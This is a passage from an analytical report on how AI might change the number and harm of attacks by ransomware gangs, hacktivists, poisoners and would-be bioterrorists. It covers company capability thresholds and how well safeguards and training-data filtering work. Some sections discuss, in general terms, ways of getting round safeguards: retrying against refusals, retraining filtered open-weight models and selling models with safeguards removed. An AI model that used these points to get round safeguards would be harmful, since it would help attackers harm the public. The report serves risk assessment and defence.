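The number of these attacks can depend on how long each one takes, even though nobody collects a ransom. If 1,000 volunteers each give ten hours a month and an attack takes five hours, they can carry out 2,000 attacks a month. If AI halves the time per attack, they can carry out 4,000, an elasticity of 1. They would carry out fewer if they only wanted to make a point, since a group that wants to shut down one ministry's website on election day needs only one attack.

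Politics probably affects the attempt rate more than cost does. A war or an election can bring in thousands of volunteers within days, and they may leave just as quickly. A modeller who measured the effect of a new AI tool during a war could mistake a rise in attempts by angry volunteers for uplift from the tool.

Attacks on infrastructure are rarer and potentially much more harmful. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a small dam in Norway and released water for about four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Ransomware gangs have to leave their victims able to recover, because recovery is what they sell, but attackers who want to cause damage do not have that limit. NotPetya, malware that the United States and Britain attributed to Russia's military, looked like ransomware when it spread in 2017, but victims who paid could not get their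 files back. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

The attempt rate and the damage per success change most for this group. The attempt rate follows events, and the damage does not depend on what a victim can pay.

### Poison for money or revenge

*Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, a study of cases since 1900 by W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University, separates *bioterrorism* from *biocrime*. Bioterrorists use or threaten to use biological agents for political, religious or other ideological aims. People commit biocrimes for personal reasons such as murder, revenge or extortion. In Carus's confirmed cases, criminals used an agent more often than terrorists did.

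In 1996, a hospital laboratory worker in Texas contaminated pastries with *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, and made 12 colleagues ill. She had the skill and access that most terrorists lack, but she was not trying to kill large numbers of people.

Cases like hers raise the attempt rate and lower the average damage. They cause errors when a modeller takes the two numbers from different sets of cases. For example, counting every poisoner as an attempt and then multiplying by the deaths expected in an epidemic would greatly overstate the risk.

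Extortion with poisons and pathogens has stayed rare, though it looks like the obvious way for a profit-seeking attacker to use such weapons. In 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkillers laced with cyanide. James Lewis demanded $1 million from the manufacturer to stop the killing. He got no money and went to prison for extortion, but prosecutors never charged anyone with the murders. In 2017, a man put poison in jars of baby food in southern Germany and demanded nearly €12 million from retailers. Police published pictures from a shop's security camera and caught him within about two weeks. A court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison.

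Becker's model explains why such crimes rarely pay. Suppose the extortionist has a 5 per cent chance of collecting $1 million and a 50 per cent chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $500,000. The expected gain is $50,000 and the expected loss from punishment is $250,000, so the crime would not be worthwhile even if the poison were free.

The chance of payment is low partly because paying gains the company little. Once a threat is credible, the company has to warn customers and recall the product anyway. It also can't check that the extortionist has no poison left, just as a company can't check that a gang has deleted stolen data. Cryptocurrency makes it easier to collect the money, but police work much harder on a threat to poison children than on a ransomware attack. Anyone willing to extort a company can make more from ransomware at less risk.

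AI could increase hoaxes, because a convincing threat costs much less than a weapon. But it does little to reduce the two main obstacles, the risk of arrest and the victim's reluctance to pay.

### Ransomware that kills patients

A hospital hit by ransomware may lose its patient records, scans and laboratory results at once. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) measured how many patients die as a result. They matched a list of attacks on American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 with records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65.

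The researchers focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have affected who was admitted. They compared these patients' death rate with that of patients who had left in the previous five weeks, then compared that difference with the one at hospitals that were not under attack. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found that deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent, and that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years.

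An earlier version of the study, in which McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay examined 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, shows how much the result depends on the comparison.

| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 1,000 patients | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|
| Others in the same state, outside the attacked hospital's area | 8 | 21% |
| Hospitals that attackers hit later | 12 | 36% |

The smaller estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.07). Deaths rose more in the most severe attacks, by 36 to 55 per cent, as one would expect if the disruption was the cause. But the researchers found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients who died may have been so ill that they would have died within weeks anyway, or the effect may have been too small to detect in that measure.

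Dividing the published estimate by 74 attacks gives about one death per attack, or 12 a year. The true number is higher because Medicare does not cover most younger patients. Ransomware gangs have therefore probably killed, unintentionally and in American hospitals alone, about as many people a year as the terrorists and insurgents in Binder's database killed worldwide (about 16).

Other evidence is weaker or mixed. Straw and colleagues cite a study in which the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good neurological condition fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent at hospitals near one that had been attacked. The lower figure could mean one patient in 22, so the numbers may be very small. McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. Straw and colleagues also report one confirmed death and 170 cases of harm after a 2024 attack on a British pathology company.

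WannaCry hit many hospitals in England's National Health Service in 2017. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients a day that week. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that affected hospitals had a mortality index about seven points higher for 2017. If the index has the usual average of 100, that is roughly 7 per cent more deaths over the year, which is too many for an attack that lasted days to explain. Hospitals with outdated computers may also have had other problems that raised their mortality.

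Gangs differ in how they treat hospitals. After one of its affiliates attacked a children's hospital in Toronto in December 2022, LockBit apologised and gave the hospital a free decryption key. But Straw and colleagues describe attackers shifting from stealing data to disrupting care, which puts a hospital under more pressure to pay because its patients are in danger.

Successful ransomware attacks on hospitals can cause deaths as well as financial loss. The number of attacks still depends on profit, so making attacks cheaper can cause more deaths even if no attacker wants anyone to die. If AI doubled the number of attacks and nothing else changed, about 12 more Medicare patients would die each year. That is far fewer than the 12,000 expected deaths that AI adds in Righetti's main scenario, but the estimate is based on deaths that researchers have measured.

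### What criminals could sell to mass-casualty attackers

If criminals sold biological skills or materials as they sell software exploits, mass-casualty attackers could buy what they lack, and more people would be able to carry out such attacks. Criminals have supplied terrorists with conventional weapons. The group that bombed trains in Madrid in 2004 got its dynamite from a former miner, partly in exchange for hashish.

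Some people have sold poisons online. In 2014, police in Florida arrested a young man who had sold abrin, a plant toxin similar to ricin, through a hidden marketplace. One buyer was a British woman who wanted to kill her mother. Other people have tried to buy ricin from sellers who turned out to be FBI agents. Most of these buyers wanted to kill one person or never explained their purpose.

Smugglers in Moldova have also offered radioactive material for sale, and the Associated Press reported in 2015 that some had sought buyers among Middle Eastern extremists. Police caught several of the smugglers by posing as customers. These cases show that some criminals would sell to terrorists, but they don't show that any terrorists were trying to buy.

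A market for biological weapons would have trouble growing. Sellers of exploits build a reputation through many small sales, but someone selling a dangerous virus might find only one genuine customer in a decade, and many of the other apparent buyers would be undercover police. The seller would also risk a life sentence, and perhaps infection, for a single payment. Without a market, a rich group could still recruit an insider by offering enough money to tempt someone with access to a laboratory.

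Selling access to AI seems a more plausible link between profit-driven criminals and mass-casualty attackers than a trade in viruses, because the same product is useful to fraudsters, hackers and terrorists. A criminal who sells stolen AI accounts or a model with its safeguards removed needn't know what any customer plans to do. Fraudsters provide enough business to keep the seller going, and a mass-casualty attacker can buy at the same low price. However, there is no good public evidence that anyone has used access bought this way to prepare a biological attack.

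### Motive or costs and returns

These cases suggest that motive is a poor guide to how the number of attacks will respond to AI.

| Attacker | Main aim | What mostly limits attacks | Likely effect of halving the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware affiliate | Money | Profit from poorer victims | Many more attacks |
| State-run thieves | Money | Skilled staff and rich targets | Little change, unless AI also replaces skilled staff |
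| Extortionist with poison | Money | Risk of arrest and refusal to pay | Little change |
| Hacktivists | A cause | Volunteers' time and interest | Up to twice as many attacks |
| Would-be epidemic attacker | Mass death | Difficulty and rare intent | Depends on latent intent |

The first three attackers all want money, but only the ransomware affiliate would clearly attack much more often. Hacktivists, who do not want money, could increase their attacks more than state-run thieves. To predict the number of attacks, it is therefore better to group attackers by what an extra attack requires of them and what they gain from it.

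Motive is still a better guide to damage than capability. The Texas laboratory worker and a person planning an epidemic might need similar skills and equipment, but the laboratory worker would stop at a dozen victims. Motive also determines who will never attack, however easy attacking becomes.

A single model of costs and returns could cover both kinds of attacker if it counted whatever an attacker values, including deaths, as part of the return. Economists do this when they model terrorism. But while researchers can trace ransoms and estimate a gang's wage bill, they can't observe how much a potential attacker wants an epidemic, so they still have to guess at the motives of mass-casualty attackers.

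## Setting assumptions about AI uplift for each kind of attacker

A modeller who has to guess at attackers' motives can at least check how much the guess matters. One way is to assume that AI helps both kinds of attacker equally and compare the results.

### The same change for both groups

Suppose an AI system halves the cost of an attempt and doubles its chance of success. In the earlier power-law example for profit-seeking attackers, α is 1.5, an attempt costs $10,000 and succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 1,000 targets are worth attacking. The AI system lowers the break-even target value from $200,000 to $50,000, which makes eight times as many targets worth attacking (4^1.5). Because each attempt is also twice as likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks rises 16-fold, from 50 to 800. Takings only quadruple, from $30 million to $120 million, because the average value of a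 target worth attacking falls from $600,000 to $150,000.

If AI doubles the chance that an attempted mass-casualty attack succeeds, and the number of attempts stays the same, the number of successful attacks doubles. If the better odds also lead people who already wanted to attack but had not tried to do so, and the number of attempts doubles, the number of successful attacks quadruples.

But criminals may not have enough people for 8,000 attacks. If each attempt takes half as much work and nobody new joins, they can manage 2,000, of which 200 succeed, also four times as many as before. They would choose the 2,000 richest targets, so their takings would rise about 2.5 times.

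| | Attempts | Successes | Takings or expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seekers with enough labour | × 8 | × 16 | × 4 |
| Profit-seekers who can only double their attempts | × 2 | × 4 | × 2.5 |
| Mass-casualty attackers, attempts fixed | × 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| Mass-casualty attackers, attempts doubled | × 2 | × 4 | × 4 |

The thesis that only criminals respond to lower costs therefore predicts the number of attacks better than it predicts the harm. Attempts could rise eight times as much for criminals as for ideological attackers, but the harm differs by a factor of two at most, because the newly profitable victims of ransomware are poorer than the old ones, while an additional epidemic would kill about as many people as the first. A little latent intent among ideological attackers is enough to eliminate the difference in harm. In this example, their attempts double when the cost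 per success falls to a quarter, which is an elasticity of only about 0.5.

Cybercrime causes more harm than the criminals' takings suggest, because even a poor victim has to repair its computers. If every successful attack also causes $50,000 in clean-up costs, total harm rises almost fivefold, from $32.5 million to $160 million.

The limit on criminal labour matters most in the first months after a new tool appears. In the example, the criminals' yearly profit rises from $20 million to about $66 million even with the limit, which gives them a strong reason to recruit or automate more of the work. A modeller could reasonably use the figure with the labour limit for the short term and the figure without it for later years.

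The same multiple also has very different effects for the two groups. If mass-casualty attackers make one attempt a century and 5 per cent succeed, quadrupling the successes raises the average from one successful attack every 2,000 years to one every 500. Nobody could detect that change from the historical record, whereas a fourfold rise in successful ransomware attacks would be obvious within months.

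### Measuring uplift for cybercrime

Estimating AI uplift for profit-seekers requires three measurements. The first is the cost per successful attack, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. This determines how small a victim can be and still be worth attacking. The second is throughput, the number of attacks a gang can complete in a month, including negotiations. The third is the number of victims that AI makes profitable to attack, since a fall in cost leads to few new attacks if hardly any potential victims are just below the break-even line.

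Most tests of AI hacking do not measure these things; they count how many security puzzles a model solves. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to use such tests to estimate the resources an attack would take. It argues that the main danger is AI drastically reducing what is needed for stages of an attack that used to take a lot of time, money or skill.

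The researchers propose tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods. They chose seven types of attack after examining more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They divide each attack into stages, from researching the victim to stealing or encrypting its data.

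The next step is to find the bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers. The researchers use timelines of real break-ins and ask experts to estimate the relative resources each stage required in past attacks. They then test whether an AI system reduces the resources needed for the bottlenecks by recording how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The results contribute to a score for how much the system could reduce the resources an attack requires.

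Bottlenecks matter because a large saving on a cheap stage changes the total little. If an attack costs $10,000, including $6,000 to get into the network and $500 to write the deceptive email, making the email free saves 5 per cent, while halving the cost of getting in saves 30 per cent.

For a single stage, the cost with AI is roughly:

cost of completing a stage = (price of a run + cost of checking the result) ÷ chance that the run succeeds

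Suppose a run costs $20, checking it costs $30 and one run in four succeeds. The stage then costs $200 on average. If a specialist would need 16 hours at $50 an hour, or $800, AI has cut the cost by three quarters. A puzzle score gives only the chance of success, so this estimate also needs cost data.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now long out of date, on 50 unpublished challenges. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. They concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack on a larger scale. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting software flaws and neglected other stages where AI could help, such as researching victims and avoiding detection.

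A price index can understate a fall in costs because buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Suppose two kinds of attack each cost $10,000 and bring in the same amount of money, and AI reduces the cost of one to $2,000. A basket with equal weights shows a 40 per cent fall, but a criminal who can carry out either attack now pays 80 per cent less. Rodriguez and colleagues propose updating the basket as attacks change, but this would help only after criminals had switched. Reporting the cost of the cheapest attack alongside the average would show the danger sooner.

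Testers could estimate the number of reachable victims by running the same AI agent, on the same budget, against copies of networks typical of companies with ten, 100 and 1,000 employees. To estimate throughput, they would need to test the whole attack and record every hour of work that people still have to do, because improving one stage can leave attackers held up at another. That is presumably what happened to the gang that was too busy to collect a ransom in October.

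### Measuring uplift for biological and chemical weapons

Cost per attack is much less informative for biological weapons, because a lower price does not show whether anyone wants to attack. The useful measurement is how many more people become able to succeed. Laboratory trials can help measure this if they record participants' training. In Righetti's model, if the share of the 20 million graduates able to make a virus rose by one percentage point, another 200,000 people could make one, which is more than the total number of biology PhDs in the model.

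A modeller must then combine this number with attempt rates that nobody can measure. The table shows the expected extra attempts per century for rates from one in 5 billion people a year to one in 50 million. Righetti's evidence from incidents and beliefs gave the same range.

| Extra people able to carry out an attack | One in 5 billion | One in 500 million | One in 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
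| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1 million | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 10 million | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

We can use a good trial to find which row of the table applies, but we have to judge attackers' intent to choose a column, and the answer changes a hundredfold between the first and last columns. If a report gives only one attempt rate, readers can't see most of this uncertainty.

For chemical weapons, where past attacks give a usable attempt rate, researchers should concentrate on whether AI helps attackers make larger quantities and disperse them effectively.

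### How AI companies set their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks that describe how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyberattacks. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

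The higher threshold covers new weapons that could be at least as harmful as COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A model reaches the threshold if it can replace that specialist.

Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but security professionals can apply for one of three levels of wider access, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

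OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sorts model capabilities into three tiers for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. A model in the second cyber tier gives small organisations substantial help by removing the bottlenecks that stop them from attacking on a larger scale, so this tier is close to a threshold for throughput. A model in the third can attack well-defended systems in new ways without human help. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier covers novices with basic relevant training who make known weapons. The third covers experts who develop new weapons and AI systems that can do all the technical work alone.

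The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets both thresholds at the point where a model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale. A version from earlier that year instead set the cyber threshold at roughly a tenfold reduction in the cost of a high-impact attack. That threshold would have been easier to test, but the same cost reduction can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how many attackers respond.

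| Company | Cyberattacks | Known biological or chemical weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold | People with a basic technical education | A well-funded team |
| OpenAI | Small organisations, then attacks without human help | Novices with basic relevant training | Experts, or AI working alone |
| Google DeepMind | Type of attacker not specified | Attackers with low to medium resources | No separate threshold |

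None of these thresholds includes an attempt rate. Calculating expected harm requires one, so Google DeepMind's staff must assume a rate when they apply theirs. Anthropic recommends that developers show that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, and that likelihood also depends on how many would try.

Anthropic gives one clue to its assumptions in a note on a 2025 revision, where it explains that its standard safeguards need not protect against sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. Its concern about weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and the few employees able to steal one hardly affected that risk. This reasoning makes sense if each person is very unlikely to attack and the danger comes from the number of people with access.

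The companies also measure uplift from different starting points. OpenAI compares novices who use its model with novices who have the tools of 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. Suppose that AI released since 2021 has raised the share of novices who can make a virus from 1 to 6 per cent, and a new model raises it to 7 per cent. OpenAI's method gives an uplift of six percentage points, while a comparison with other available tools gives one. Using the 2021 starting point keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed, but the comparison with other available tools is better for deciding whether withholding this particular model would prevent much harm.

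OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This per-incident threshold suits epidemics better than cybercrime. If AI led to 10,000 more ransomware attacks that each did $500,000 of damage, the total would be $5 billion, but no single attack would come near the threshold. The second cyber tier partly addresses this by covering the volume of attacks.

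### What the highest cyber threshold misses

One model, Astra, has already reached "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber capabilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the then-unreleased model had reached that threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded on 1 September that it had. A Critical model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

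The label comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older safety policy that the company still uses alongside the newer document. Under the framework, OpenAI may not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a "Critical" model it must also have safeguards during development. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the policy.

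The Critical threshold is a reasonable guide to attacks on power companies and banks, but it has little relevance to most cybercrime. The AI tools that spread in autumn 2026 relied on known vulnerabilities, so a model well below that threshold can cause a large rise in attacks on small businesses if it is cheap and fast.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, also criticizes the High threshold. It calls the threshold vague and objects that it depends on automating attacks, since AI might greatly help human hackers before it can replace them. A tool that lets one person do the work of five would still leave a human in charge, but measuring the hours of human work per attack would detect the speedup.

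### What safeguards do

Safeguards can make an attack slower or more expensive, or take away something the attacker needs. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes five current practices. Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data or train the model afterwards to refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is in use, they can monitor its users and restrict who gets access. They also test models before release, which helps them choose among the other four practices.

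Suppose that, in the earlier example, AI has reduced the cost of each attack to $5,000, and monitoring and closed accounts then add $1,000. The break-even value rises from $50,000 to $60,000, and 1,900 targets, about 24 per cent, are no longer worth attacking, although the criminals lose only about 9 per cent of their takings because those targets are the poorest.

If the criminals only have enough labour for 2,000 attacks, the same $1,000 prevents none of them. The least valuable of their 2,000 targets is worth about $126,000, so they would keep attacking it until an attempt cost $12,600. A delay would work better, because if closed accounts make each attack take 25 per cent longer, the same people can carry out only 1,600. Safeguards should therefore slow criminals down when they have more targets worth attacking than they can attack.

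Small obstacles do little to stop someone determined to cause an epidemic who has already set aside a year for it. A safeguard that blocks 90 per cent of criminal requests could prevent a great deal of fraud, but a person who can try 20 different ways round it has an 88 per cent chance of getting through at least once, assuming the tries are independent. If it blocks 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. Closing accounts quickly makes a large difference because it limits the number of tries. With only three tries against the 90 per cent safeguard, the chance is 27 per cent.

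Stopping a committed attacker requires blocking an essential step. If an attack has four steps and the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each, the overall chance of success is about 6 per cent. Reducing the chance at three of the steps to 40 per cent roughly halves the total, while making one step impossible reduces it to zero. Blocking AI advice is rarely the best option, since the attacker may find another model or a helpful expert. Materials may be easier to control. For example, companies that make DNA to order can refuse to supply sequences from dangerous viruses, though Righetti warns that future AI might help attackers evade this screening.

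A mass-casualty attacker who is prevented from starting an epidemic may switch to a bomb, which is still bad but kills far fewer people than an epidemic could. By contrast, when one company improves its defences and a ransomware gang attacks a similar company instead, society gains almost nothing. Redirecting attackers is therefore much more valuable when the original weapon could have killed millions.

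Weaker barriers still help against people who are half committed. On Righetti's figures, 32 per cent of those who work on an attack for a month would continue for three. If they then give up at a steady rate, about 20 per cent would continue for six. A safeguard that made no step impossible but lengthened the work from three months to six would therefore stop more than a third of the people who would otherwise have finished.

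At the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends safeguards that individuals and small teams can't easily bypass with any reliability, and protection against opportunistic theft of the model. At the higher threshold, the safeguards should also work against well-funded teams. This fits the idea that an attacker's commitment and resources determine how strong a barrier must be, though some lone attackers may be more persistent than Anthropic assumes.

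The commentary on OpenAI's framework suggests that misuse of a model is less serious if its developer can withdraw it, because people will probably notice small cases before large ones occur. This argument is convincing for cybercrime, since a developer might see hundreds of minor attacks before a very damaging one. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because an attacker could spend months preparing in private and the first visible case could be an epidemic. It also doesn't apply to open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw.

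### Filtering Kimi's training data

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the misuse of an open-weight model by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so the filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

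How much filtering hinders criminals depends on whether they can retry. If the scores were chances of completing one step of an attack, and the attacker could repeat a failed step at no risk, each step would take about 12 per cent more tries, and almost every attack would still be possible. If instead an attack needed ten steps in a row and any failure exposed it, the chance of completing all ten would fall from 37 to 12 per cent. Filtering might therefore protect a company with alert defenders quite well but do very little for one that ignores warnings.

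These figures only illustrate the range, because a test score is not the same as the chance of completing a step in a real attack. Anyone who downloads the model can also train it on the missing material, though this takes some time and skill. A ransomware group could spread that effort over hundreds of attacks or sell the retrained model to other criminals.

Moonshot's filtering probably made some attacks a little harder and stopped few committed criminals. Much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at ordinary programming, so a developer cannot remove it without making the model much worse at programming. Filtering could work better for biological weapons, because rare knowledge about making a particular virus is easier to separate from the rest of biology. But it would have to remove nearly all of that knowledge, since an attacker needs only one working method.

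### When attackers adapt

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues against using fixed probabilities for terrorism at all. Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as power plants, where equipment failures are not timed to do the most damage. Terrorists study their options, learn from what defenders do, and may know things about their own plans that the defenders' experts do not.

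Suppose defenders expect ten attacks a year, eight by a method that works 10 per cent of the time and two by a method that works 5 per cent of the time. They should expect 0.9 successes a year. If they block the better method and assume that nothing else changes, they will predict 0.1 successes. If all the attackers who used that method switch to the other one, the expected number is 0.5, so the block prevents half as many successes as the defenders predicted.

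Good information about the average attacker can mislead too. Suppose ten groups are interested in a biological weapon, but only one has a member skilled enough to make it. Experts who don't know which group that is would be correct to give each a 10 per cent chance of success. If they also expect one group in ten to attack, they predict 0.1 successes. But if each group knows whether it can succeed, only the skilled group attacks, and it succeeds. The estimate is ten times too low, even though the experts were right about both the average chance of success and the share of groups that would attack.

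This is a serious problem for models that multiply independent estimates, including the equation at the start of this report. AI could make it worse by helping people judge whether their plans would work, which would encourage the most capable attackers and discourage the rest.

Modellers can deal with some of this problem by replacing fixed numbers with rules for how attackers respond. The power-law calculation does this for criminals by letting the number of attacks change with their cost. For terrorists, a modeller can assume they will choose the best method still available once a safeguard is in place, then estimate how much the safeguard reduces the harm. Brown and Cox similarly recommend choosing defences that work reasonably well across the different probabilities that attackers might act on.

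Their objection applies much less to estimates of ability. A terrorist can choose a different weapon after reading a risk report, but the report does not change how many graduates can grow a virus in a laboratory. The number of people able to attack is therefore a safer basis for policy than a forecast of which attack someone will choose.

### Whether to put numbers on attempt rates

Other critics argue that nobody should quantify attempt rates that could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because a precise-looking number may persuade officials that analysts know more than they do. Righetti points out that two earlier analysts, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached very different conclusions. In a 2005 survey, experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 per cent. Insurgents in Iraq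 set off chlorine bombs during that time, so whether the forecast looks right may depend on what counts as an attack.

Even if a company doesn't estimate how often people will attempt attacks, its release decisions still assume a rate. A company that releases a powerful biology model without safeguards is acting as if attempts are extremely rare, while one that refuses to release it is acting as if they are fairly common. A company can make this assumption explicit, without knowing the true rate, by calculating the attempt rate at which its decision would change.

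Suppose a model would enable another million people to make and release a virus. By Righetti's estimates, each attempt would cause 500,000 deaths on average. Righetti treats 12,000 deaths as equivalent to about $100 billion, so the expected harm per attempt is about $4 trillion.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Extra risk removed | Attempt rate at which it is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users | $100 million | 90% | One in 37 billion people a year |
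| Withholding the model | $10 billion | 100% | One in 420 million people a year |

With these invented costs, monitoring is worthwhile even at one in 5 billion, the lowest rate in the earlier range, so people who disagree about intent can still agree to monitor. Withholding the model is worthwhile at one in 50 million but not at one in a billion, so the disagreement about intent matters for that decision. Withholding would also prevent much less harm if a competitor released a similar model soon afterwards.

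The other factors are also uncertain. If an attempt were a tenth as likely to start an epidemic and the epidemic killed a tenth as many people, monitoring would be worthwhile only at rates above about one in 370 million, so the case for it would then depend on intent too.

Righetti reports that specialists in terrorism risk recommend simple models, a representative range of expert opinion and a written discussion of what the numbers leave out. Some call the result "semi-quantitative". This seems about right for attempt rates. An analyst who publishes a range, and the attempt rate at which each decision would change, gives critics something specific to dispute.
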